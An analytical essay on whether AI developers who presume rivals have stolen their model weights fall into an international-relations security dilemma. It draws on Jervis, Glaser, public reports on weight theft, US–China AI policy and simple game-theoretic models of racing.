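# The security dilemma between AI developers who presume their models have been stolen

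## What it means to presume that a rival already has the model

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Each model is stored as a large computer file, and investors, researchers and members of Congress have warned that a foreign intelligence service could copy it. Some people go further and think a developer should assume a rival already has the file, although nobody has detected a theft.

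That assumption could change how developers compete, because a company that thinks it has lost its lead has different reasons to hurry than one that thinks its lead is safe. It also raises what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, even if nobody wants to attack. How well that description fits depends partly on what the file is and on what a developer believes when it presumes the file has been stolen.

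### What a thief would take

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that computers adjust over and over during training to improve the model's answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could respond to AI threats, quotes researchers at the think tank RAND, who say that the weights embody the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements behind a model. They add that in some but not all cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

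A thief without the chips to run a large model gains little from stealing its weights, and the weights don't include the training code or training data. They also date from the time of the theft, so a developer that keeps working will eventually have a better model.

The nearest lawful equivalent to a stolen model is an open-weight model, whose developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. Users can retrain such a model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to bring similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations, because a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a company towards caution. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a rival state that stole the weights could erase what might be years of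 technological advantage, and that the theft could worsen racing between countries.

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer's model would keep answering customers as before. The developer would learn of the theft only from an odd entry in the access records, a large transfer out of the network, an informant, or something the thief later did with the model. A competent spy service would try to hide the access and the transfer, and a government that used the model only in secret projects might never do anything with it that the developer could notice.

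A year without an alarm is reassuring only to a developer that would have noticed a theft. Let *p* be the developer's initial estimate of the chance of a theft, and *d* the chance that it would detect one. If there are no false alarms, the chance that a theft took place even though no alarm sounded is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. For illustration, let *p* be 20%. After a year without an alarm, a developer that would catch nine thefts in ten can lower its estimate to about 2%, while one that would catch only one in ten can lower it to about 18%.

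### Knowing, suspecting, presuming and planning

Someone who says that a rival "has" a model may be in any of four states of mind, and the sensible response depends on which one.

A developer *knows* its model has been stolen when, for example, investigators find a copy on someone else's machine. It *suspects* theft when specific evidence suggests it, such as an unexplained data transfer about the size of the model, or a rival's product that makes the same unusual mistakes. An investigation can strengthen or weaken that suspicion.

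Presuming a theft, unlike suspecting one, means acting as if a rival has the model weights without evidence that it does. Someone who presumes a theft usually has general reasons, such as the rival's skilled spies or the laboratory's poor security. These reasons may justify a high estimate of the probability of theft, but they are not evidence that these particular weights were stolen. In the worked example above, presuming theft means treating a probability of 18%, or 2%, as 100%. A search that finds nothing can reduce suspicion, but it does not weaken the presumption, because a theft that left no trace would produce the same result.

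The presumption can also serve as a *planning rule*. Security staff commonly design their defences as though an intruder were already inside the network, so they divide up access, encrypt what they can and watch for unusual behaviour by insiders. They can do this without believing that the intruder exists. If the assumption is wrong, the company has spent money on security measures it probably needed anyway. A chief executive who takes the presumption as fact, and cuts safety testing to win back a lead that was never lost, makes a much more serious mistake. The rule and the factual claim can sound identical in a meeting, which is one way that a rule meant for the security department might turn into a belief about the rival.

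### What is on the public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they did find reasons to think it possible. Some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and hackers had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

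The public evidence had changed little by the autumn of 2026. At the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their models' weights, and warned that one theft could wipe out the American lead. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on the letters, describes the known cases of weight theft as few. "Few" allows for cases that "no confirmed" would exclude, but neither wording supports the claim that a rival government holds a current frontier model. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and sits on the committee most concerned with the question, yet he still had to ask the companies for this data, so the shortage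 of publicly known cases may partly reflect what they choose to disclose.

Related thefts and alleged thefts are easier to find. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The American accusations of 2026 mostly concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and copies some capability without taking the weights. They include a joint advisory from three US agencies, reported by Defense One (2026), and a finding by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Neither kind of case shows that a rival has the model's weights.

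### One premise, opposite policies

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, voiced this presumption in March 2024 during an online argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. He wrote that American AI laboratories had the security of Swiss cheese. In a fuller passage, which Leopold Aschenbrenner later reproduced in *Situational Awareness*, Andreessen said his "own assumption" was that all of them were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". He cited no particular intrusion but argued that one would be easy, since a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug in USB sticks. He did not mention model weights.

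Andreessen's stated conclusion was that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his explanation that he did not want the state to intervene, and that he was largely mocking OpenAI's turn to closed development. On that reading, the argument is a reductio: if AI really were like the atomic bomb, private secrecy would be inadequate, so people who defend secrecy by that comparison should either call in the government or drop the comparison. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, which is a much weaker claim than Andreessen's that the theft was already happening every night.

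Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay three months later and wanted the reverse policy. He did not presume that stolen weights had already ended the United States' lead. He thought the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would do China little good without the underlying recipe. He forecast that within 12 to 24 months the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. That period ended in June 2026, and it is hard to tell from the public record whether he was right, because an idea someone remembers is even harder to trace than a copied file.

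Aschenbrenner most feared the later theft of a model able to automate AI research. If China took the weights just as such models began to speed up their own development, it could start the same process at once. An American lead of one or two years, which he considered a reasonable margin for getting safety right, might shrink to one or two months, and both countries would then race with no margin. *Situational Awareness* therefore calls for data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, strict vetting and monitoring of staff, and government help, without which, he argued, no company could keep out a determined Chinese effort.

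He thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the crucial details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms manage to protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He also disagreed with people who would rather outrun the leaks than stop them. He argued that a country would gain an advantage from research at 90% of full speed if it kept the results at home, but none from full-speed research that a rival instantly stole.

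Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, drew the opposite lesson from the difficulty of keeping secrets. In a talk reported by Columbia Business School, he observed that even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, failed to keep spies out. He argued that clamping down on AI research would only slow American innovation, and that the United States should compete by keeping the technology open so that everybody can work on it. The show notes to a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), posted that April, make the harsher claim that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". The phrase is the firm's summary and may not be Horowitz's own. The argument about Chinese nationals is a bad one, because employees' citizenship is no evidence that any of them passed anything on. The Manhattan Project is a better argument,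 but it shows only that strict secrecy can fail, without showing how much time the secrecy gained.

These three men agree that security at the laboratories is weak. They part over whether better security would work. If every secret will leak whatever a laboratory does, secrecy is pure cost; if good locks would hold for even a year, going without them gives that year away. Presumed theft cannot decide between these views, because it concerns a file that has supposedly gone, while the policy concerns the next one. (Andreessen and Horowitz also run the same firm, which has money in AI start-ups, so theirs are not two independent opinions.)

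### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese authorities also worry about leaks and have restricted travel in response. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, out of concern about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect on 15 September also let the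 state bar citizens from leaving if they break the regulations on technology imports and exports.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has also issued public warnings. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry warned of data leaks and unauthorised transfers abroad through the grey-market relay services that Chinese developers use to reach American models such as Claude. Another warning publicised cases from older industries, including insiders who leaked semiconductor technology and a rare-earth executive who took bribes to hand over state secrets, according to Global Times.

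This is good evidence that Chinese officials fear foreign spying, but much weaker evidence that they presume an American company has their models. The travel rules restrict people, and may be partly intended to keep scarce engineers at home; the two Bloomberg reports mention official alarm at Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights of major models for anyone to download, which leaves Beijing with know-how and unreleased work to guard. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) says that both countries have accused each other of stealing the capabilities of AI models, but it does not identify the Chinese accusation. On the evidence so far, both countries fear espionage, but only Americans have said they presume that their own country's laboratories are already compromised.

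### The proposed loop

Neither Andreessen nor Horowitz nor Aschenbrenner argued that developers should go faster because a rival already has their models. Aschenbrenner came closest, and he offered the race that a theft would cause as a reason for better locks. The step from presumed theft to greater speed is easy to imagine all the same, and it opens a proposed loop with three links:

1. **Presumed theft leads to racing.** A developer that presumes a rival holds its weights counts its lead as lost. It then develops AI faster than it would choose to if rivals were not a concern, usually with less time for safety work.
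2. **Racing makes espionage more valuable.** Faster progress gives the rival more to gain from a copy and more to fear from falling behind, so the rival spies harder.
3. **Espionage deepens suspicion.** Signs of spying, or the mere expectation of it, make the rival look more hostile. The developer becomes readier to presume the next theft, and the cycle starts again.

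## The security dilemma and whether AI developers are in one

The proposed loop is a version of the security dilemma, an older idea about states. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits John Herz with identifying it in 1950. Herz described groups living side by side with no government over them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to defend itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and gather power too, and this continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

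The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the security dilemma its usual definition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the dilemma exists because many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies, so Britain threatened them whether it meant to or not. By contrast, a householder can put bars on the windows without making anyone else less safe.

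Many rivalries are not security dilemmas. A clear case has four features:

1. **No authority above the parties.** Nobody can make rules for both sides and enforce them.
2. **No wish to exploit.** Each side would be content to keep what it has.
3. **Uncertainty about motives.** Neither side can be sure what the other wants, or what its next leaders will want.
4. **Protection that harms others.** The steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

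Few real rivals have no wish at all to exploit each other, and Glaser later relaxed that condition.

### Three things a developer might do

A developer that presumes a rival has its weights could harden its security, develop faster, or spy on the rival to find out.

Hardening security protects an AI developer with little threat to its rivals, much as bars on the windows protect a house. Encrypting the weights and vetting staff take nothing away from a rival that had no plans to steal the weights. Jervis judged the hardening of missile sites the same way, calling it purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier.

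A country's strong defences can still worry other countries if they free it to act elsewhere. Jervis cites a 1936 remark by Germany's foreign minister, reported by Churchill, that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not get in and would rethink their foreign policies. A developer that was far ahead and could stop its models from leaking might similarly worry people who expected its government to use the lead against them. Secrecy also leaves outsiders guessing about what a laboratory is building. These drawbacks are real but much smaller than those of the alternatives, and a developer that only improved its security would be a poor example of a security dilemma.

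Developing faster makes others less safe. A model that is better at writing software is probably also better at finding flaws in other people's software, and a rival government has to consider both uses. But it is doubtful whether speed counts as protection. A company that hurries because customers will pay for a better model would do so even if it felt safe. Only the extra speed that comes from fear of a rival is part of the security dilemma. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a company's speed comes from fear, since companies buy the same chips and hire the same engineers for either reason.

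Jervis noted that states often cannot tell one another's motives from their weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that assuming the worst is bad reasoning, because evidence that doesn't help to identify a motive should leave the observer's estimate unchanged. A laboratory that sees a rival speed up, and knows that either greed or fear could explain it, has no grounds for deciding that the rival is greedy.

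The other gap is in explaining why a side that builds up its forces should end up less secure than before it started. If the other side matches the buildup, the first side loses only the advantage it has just gained. For AI developers there is a plausible explanation, though it has little to do with attack. Two developers that speed up equally may keep the same distance between them, but if each has less time to test its models, both face a greater risk of accidents.

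Spying is harder to classify. A government might break into a foreign laboratory only to learn how capable its models are, and what it found might even reassure it. The laboratory would have trouble telling this from theft, because a spy who can read files can often copy them, and perhaps damage them too. Copying the weights gives the spy's employer a capability as well as information. If the employer wanted that capability for profit, the theft is plainly exploitation, and the victim faces no dilemma.

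### The four worlds

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis split this variable into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked, which mostly affects crises, because a state that expects to lose by waiting may attack even though it would prefer peace.

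The other variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When they can, states that want only to keep what they have can buy defensive weapons, recognise one another by their purchases, and get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. The distinction is often blurred. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, for example, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without using them to cover the battlefield.

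Together the variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that want only safety behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma, but states can often all be secure at once. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get warning of it. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

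Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world at the top right. He placed Europe before the First World War in two different boxes. Its leaders believed that offence had a great advantage, so they behaved much as states would in the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage, and if the leaders had understood this, they could have lived in the doubly stable world. A developer that wrongly presumes its model has been stolen could make a similar mistake, reacting to a theft that its security had prevented.

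### Where AI belongs

Two contests are under way, and they belong in different boxes. One is between people who want to steal model weights and people who guard them. Guarding weights is fairly easy to distinguish from stealing them, and offence may well have the advantage, given the doubts about data-centre security that Bengio and colleagues reported. That puts this contest in the bottom-left box, where a developer can protect itself without threatening anyone, although the protection may be expensive and may fail.

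Racing concerns the other contest, which is over what a more capable model lets its owner do. Offence and defence look alike in this contest because the same general-purpose model can help a hospital, a bank and an air force. A foreign government that learns of a larger training run cannot tell from its size which of them will benefit.

Whether offence has the advantage depends on how much a lead is worth. If being a few months ahead let one country disable another's computer networks and nuclear forces before it could respond, AI would belong in the doubly dangerous box. No government is publicly known to have gained anything like that power from AI. Countries with nuclear weapons can still retaliate, and a country that is behind can partly catch up cheaply through distillation or by downloading open weights. The top right box therefore fits better for now. The dilemma is real, but both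 sides could be reasonably safe as long as neither insisted on being far ahead.

Aschenbrenner's argument about automated research is the main reason to doubt this placement, because it implies that a lead of a few months could become very large while a cautious government was still waiting for proof. Jervis observed that states that can survive being cheated have time, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. People who expect a lead to be decisive think they don't have that time. They may be wrong, but no one should be very confident either way, because such judgements have been wrong before. Europe's leaders misjudged the balance between offence and defence before both world wars. Early analyses of the 1973 war concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later ones cast doubt on that.

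Offence and defence in AI may also be easier to tell apart than the placement assumes. Diplomats argued over the same distinction for ordinary weapons between the world wars. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, held that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some cases were clearly on one side of the line even if nobody could say exactly where it ran. An AI system that finds and repairs software flaws is plainly different from one that exploits them in an enemy's power stations. But Simon's answer works better for these finished systems than for the models underneath them, which are what developers race to build.

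Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this way of thinking about the dilemma. He argues that great powers are always under it and that it nearly always makes them compete for the means to security. If he is right, the United States and China would almost certainly compete over AI whichever category it belonged in. But his theory is about great powers, and it would be hard to justify applying it to two companies in San Francisco.

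### Companies under one government

Companies in the same country have an authority above them. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its employees to obtain trade secrets. The courts gave xAI a way to respond to the alleged theft without stealing something back. In the case of the former Google engineer, federal prosecutors brought the charges themselves. Employment contracts and regulators can also discourage theft before it leads to a court case.

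The stakes are also lower for companies than for states. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A company that loses a secret may lose a great deal of money or even go bankrupt, but its rival won't take it over by force.

Companies also fail the condition about exploitation, because a business is supposed to take its competitors' customers. Investors would soon lose patience with a chief executive who didn't try. When two American laboratories race to release a product first, "competition" describes the situation well.

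Something like the dilemma still exists in safety testing. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them test new models for longer, yet hurry because it cannot rely on the others to wait. Courts can punish a company for taking a rival's secrets, but not for releasing a model early unless a law or contract forbids it. Competitors that privately agreed to slow down might be investigated by competition authorities.

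Even so, by Jervis's own distinction, this problem seems to be a stag hunt rather than a security dilemma. In a stag hunt, the hunters would all rather catch a stag together, but they chase rabbits because they don't trust one another to keep to the plan. Extra testing by one laboratory doesn't endanger the others, but each laboratory fears being the only one to do it.

### When a foreign state stands behind the rival

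The law protects a company less well against foreign thieves. An American court can try an engineer who lives in California but can do little about an intelligence officer in Beijing, and no court above the two governments could force either of them to return a stolen model. A company facing a state-backed thief therefore has the problem Jervis described, but few of a state's means of dealing with it. It cannot negotiate a treaty, and it would probably break American law if it hacked into the thief's computers to look for its weights. It can improve its security, try to stay ahead, or ask its own government for help.

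The foreign state may also give little weight to the company's intentions. If Google trains a larger model to win customers, officials in Beijing have reason to ask what the American military could do with it, just as Americans can ask about Alibaba and the Chinese military. Similarly, Britain's navy protected trade, but other countries still had to consider what else it could do. The people who approve a training run may not be thinking about national security, but they cannot promise how their government will use the model, now or in ten years.

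Any security dilemma is therefore mainly between the American and Chinese governments, and companies can make it worse without meaning to. A mistaken presumption of theft is also more serious between countries than within one. If OpenAI wrongly accused xAI, a judge could eventually dismiss the case, but nobody is in a position to do the same if American companies and officials wrongly presume that China has their models.

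### Rivals that want more than security

Besides safety, the United States and China both want the income and influence that come with leading in AI, and the American complaints about distillation describe someone trying to gain at another's expense. The condition that neither side wishes to exploit the other therefore fails if read strictly. Glaser reports that Randall Schweller, another scholar of international relations, holds that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists, so on Schweller's view there would be none here.

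A related objection is that everyone who wants security can have it at the same time, except where there are strong incentives to strike first. On this view, serious conflict is usually a sign that somebody wants something other than security. Jervis would have accepted much of this, since he thought that states content with what they have could all be highly secure when defence had the advantage.

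In AI, a first strike might mean sabotaging a rival's data centres before it could finish a decisive model. If no such model is in prospect, there is little reason to strike, and the objection has force. But it deals better with timing than with cost, because two sides with no reason to strike first can still spend heavily to keep up with each other when neither is sure what the other wants. That is enough to sustain the loop.

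Glaser answered by separating greed from insecurity. A greedy state, in his sense, wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, though it may also be insecure. Unilateral concessions to a greedy state that feels secure are always a mistake, but restraint toward one that feels insecure may still be wise, because the benefit of calming its fears could outweigh the disadvantage of being militarily weaker. Glaser did not think anyone could say in general which effect would be larger, because that takes a detailed model of the particular rivalry. On this view, Chinese spying and the speed of American AI development can both be motivated partly by greed and still be part of a security dilemma, and the practical question is how much of each comes from fear.

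Glaser added that good intentions would not be enough to end the dilemma, even if both sides could see them. If Beijing became convinced that Washington wanted only security, it could still expect trouble, because a state that wants only security may go to war to get it. To feel safe, Beijing would also have to know that Washington did not fear it. An American official who declares that China already has America's best models is telling Beijing that Washington does fear it.

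## Whether presumed theft makes a developer go faster

A developer that thinks a rival has copied its model might speed up, carry on as before or slow down. The presumption alone does not settle which. The argument for speeding up needs four further premises:

1. The rival can run the stolen model and build on it.
2. Having the model shortens the developer's lead.
3. Going faster will restore the lead.
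4. The rival will not steal the extra progress as well.

People who make the argument rarely state the last premise, and it is the hardest one to defend.

### Whether the rival can use the model

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and China is short of them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies partly make up the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them and, most of all, renting them in other countries. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A company that can do this could also run a stolen model abroad, so the chip shortage makes a theft less useful but not useless.

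Building a better model takes much more computing power than running a stolen one for a small team, and a thief would still need that computing power even if the stolen model could do research. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, estimates that AI systems that helped as much as making every employee ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. This rough estimate suggests that a thief with few chips would get less out of such a model than its owner does.

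The ratio of 16 to 1 may exaggerate the handicap. It compares whole countries, and American companies use many of their chips to answer customers' questions. If the Chinese government put most of the country's chips into one project, the gap between that project and the largest American training runs could be smaller than 16 to 1.

If a shortage of chips limits the thief, an American government that presumes theft can keep chips scarce instead of speeding up development. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips.

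### How much of the lead a copy removes

According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as the best American models did six and a half months earlier. Copying the best American model on the market can therefore remove at most about six and a half months of lead. Copying an unreleased model could also remove that model's lead over released models.

Distillation has already removed much of the American lead over China. Researchers estimate that China would be about 13 months behind if computing power alone determined the gap, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of it. An American company can therefore explain much of its lost lead without presuming that anyone stole its models.

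The remaining gap is also some evidence against theft on a large scale. If Chinese companies had been getting "nightly downloads" of American research and code, as Andreessen assumed, their models would probably be less than six months behind. A shortage of chips could explain part of the delay, and a government might withhold a stolen model from companies that publish theirs. But the more that people who presume theft have to rely on such explanations, the less the supposed theft seems to have helped the thief.

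How long the damage lasts depends on why the leader was ahead. If the leader started earlier and both sides now advance at the same pace, one theft permanently erases its head start. If it is ahead because it has more chips, it will regain a lead over the thief without speeding up. The 13-month estimate favours the second explanation, at least for the United States and China, because it derives a gap from computing power alone.

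### An example with numbers

A worked example from an online debate about model theft shows how a theft could frighten even a country that is well ahead. Country X has a model that can do about 90% of AI research. X needs two more steps to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and each step takes 4 months at full speed. Country Y has a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Without theft, Y would need another 18 months (likely range 12 to 24) to build a model like X's current one.

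Neither country knows these figures exactly. X thinks there is an 80% chance that each of Y's steps will take between 5 and 80 months. In the example, X can count on 17 months before Y reaches superintelligence if there is no theft, made up of at least 12 for Y to catch up, plus 5 more. With theft, X has to fear that only 5 months are left.

There is a slip in this calculation. The range of 5 to 80 months is for one step, but the example uses it for the whole journey, which has two. Counting both steps gives longer times:

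| Months until Y reaches superintelligence | Without theft | With theft |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time X fears, as the example has it | 17 | 5 |
| Shortest time X fears, counting both steps | 22 | 10 |
| Central estimate | 58 | 40 |

X's central estimate is that it will finish in 8 months, and it expects Y to take 40 even after the theft. X could give half its computing to safety research and, by the same arithmetic, finish in 16 months, still two years ahead of Y.

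The pressure to hurry comes from the unlikely cases in which Y is much faster than X expects and X is much slower. These cases remain possible after the slip is corrected. X's own steps might take 8 months each, or 16 in all, and Y might need only 10. In the example, each country regards the other's victory as not much better than extinction, and neither can check whether the other keeps a promise to spend half its computing on safety. A country in that position could reasonably base its policy on a small chance of losing.

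The example probably overstates the probability of the tails. If the remaining steps are hard, they will be hard for both countries, and the one with a fifth of the computing power will still take about five times as long. Y wins only if X has misjudged something about Y in particular, such as how many chips Y has, how good its researchers are or how much testing it is willing to skip. X would learn more about the danger it faces by studying those things than by widening its range of estimates for how hard superintelligence is to build.

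The example also assumes that X knows about the theft. A developer that thought theft was 18% likely would expect, on average, to have lost about 3 months of its lead over Y, while one that presumed theft would treat all 18 months as lost.

### Whether speed restores the lead

Suppose a theft wipes out a six-month lead, and the two sides would otherwise advance at the same pace. A developer that then worked 25% faster would need two years to get six months ahead again, or one year if it worked 50% faster, provided the rival didn't speed up in response.

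There is some experimental evidence that presumed theft would make a developer go faster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more. Each Unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

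Across 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. It raised the odds by roughly 80% in the baseline case of the fullest statistical model. Players seem to have matched each other's Unsafe choices, and if AI developers do the same, speeding up will win back less than a simple calculation would give.

The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to disappear or even reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after both of their preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and people's taste for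 it, had failed. The players were also reacting to a real opponent's moves, whereas a developer that presumes theft is reacting to a move it has not seen.

A laboratory's options for going faster are also limited. It can't double its chips in a month, and the AI Lab Watch estimate suggests that extra effort from its current staff would have a limited effect. Cutting the weeks set aside for testing is easier, so a sudden decision to hurry is likely to reduce safety. The laboratory can cut those weeks only once per model, so the gain in speed soon runs out.

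### One theft or continuing access

Developers usually presume a theft because spies are skilled and security is poor, and these reasons apply equally to the next model unless something has changed. By building that model faster, a developer would then also get it to the rival sooner.

A single theft calls for a different response than continuing access. After a single theft, a developer that has fixed its security keeps its later work to itself, so working faster adds to its lead. If the rival copies every new model after a fixed delay, the developer's lead in months always equals that delay, however fast it works. Its lead in capability is the delay multiplied by the rate of progress, so it grows if the developer speeds up.

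Suppose the developer's best models improve by 15 points a year on some index of capability, and the rival gets each one two months late. The developer is then always two months ahead, a lead of 2.5 points. If it doubles its speed, it is still two months ahead, but its lead grows to 5 points. The rival's stolen models then also improve by 30 points a year instead of 15.

The value of the extra 2.5 points depends on what the lead is for. A wider gap in capability might matter a great deal in a military confrontation. But a developer that wants time to test a model before anyone else has it, or a government that wants time to negotiate, gains no time, because the lead is still two months. Both are worse off, because they have more new capability to test or negotiate about in that time.

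Better security improves the lead more than faster development does. If the developer kept its old pace but made the thief take four months instead of two, its lead would also be 5 points, and the developer would have twice as long to use it. Aschenbrenner's remark that a country gains no advantage from research a rival instantly steals describes the extreme case, in which the delay is zero and so the lead is zero at any speed.

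A developer can fairly easily make its weights take longer to steal. The file for a leading model may run to several terabytes, so closing most of the fast connections out of the data centres will make copying it much slower and easier to notice. Ideas are harder to hold back, so going faster works better against a rival that has stolen one file than against a rival with a source on the research staff.

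### How better security could encourage a race

Continuing theft might even slow development. In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan infers from two extreme cases that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive. In the first, anyone can steal any model, so nobody gains profit or military advantage from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. In the second, nobody can steal a model, so the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, and all of them have a huge incentive to get there first. By the same logic, a developer that presumes its next model will leak has less reason to hurry.

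In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual argument for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that both hold back get 3 points each, and two that both race get 2 each. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

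Copying can change the order of these payoffs. Suppose copying closes a fraction *c* of the gap between a lone racer and the country that held back, and perfect copying would leave both with 2 points, since both would then have a model built in a hurry. The lone racer gets 4 − 2*c* and the other country gets 2*c*. Once *c* is more than a half, racing alone is worth less than the 3 points from holding back together, so neither country has a reason to race first. A country that expects the other to race still does better by racing too, unless copying is perfect. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt (also called an assurance game). Better security lowers *c*, and if *c* falls below a half, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

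Jordan pointed out that, if this reasoning were right, nobody would invest much in AGI while security is poor, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated goal of building it. Chinese companies are also hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because most of them publish the weights of their best models, which lets anyone copy them, and still keep building new ones. Publishing the weights does seem to reduce their earnings. 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

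The likely explanation is that companies and governments want different things from a lead. A foreign spy service that copies OpenAI's model and keeps it secret takes none of OpenAI's customers, so investors can still expect a return. The same theft takes away much of what the American government hoped to gain from being ahead. Presumed theft should therefore weaken a government's motive for racing more than a company's, and companies currently do most of the development.

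Another objection is about timing. Some participants in the debate that produced the example of X and Y doubted that anyone would choose between good security and none. They expected governments to impose strict security sooner or later, and asked what would happen if it came late. Suppose an American company with weak security builds a model for commercial reasons that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it straight away. The US government then takes over the company's security and makes further theft very hard.

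Theft followed by tighter security may be the worst order of events. The theft has brought the rival close, and the new security means that whoever builds the next model can keep it from being stolen, so both countries have strong reasons to hurry. If the security had come earlier, the United States would have kept a longer lead and could have used some of it for testing or bargaining. Without the security, neither side could have expected to keep a lead, though each might have known how good the other's models were. A pause to install the security might reduce the pressure to race, but only if it came after the dangerous model existed, and a government in a hurry might skip it.

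Security is also likely to come late. *AI Security Priorities* lists tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among the ten most important things for the field to develop, so nobody can count on having it soon. AI Lab Watch said Anthropic was the only AI company that ultimately planned to protect its weights against states, and doubted even that plan. The possible harm from good security is therefore a poor reason to delay it. Anyone who takes Jordan's argument seriously has more reason to want security in place before a model worth racing over exists.

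### Close races and uneven ones

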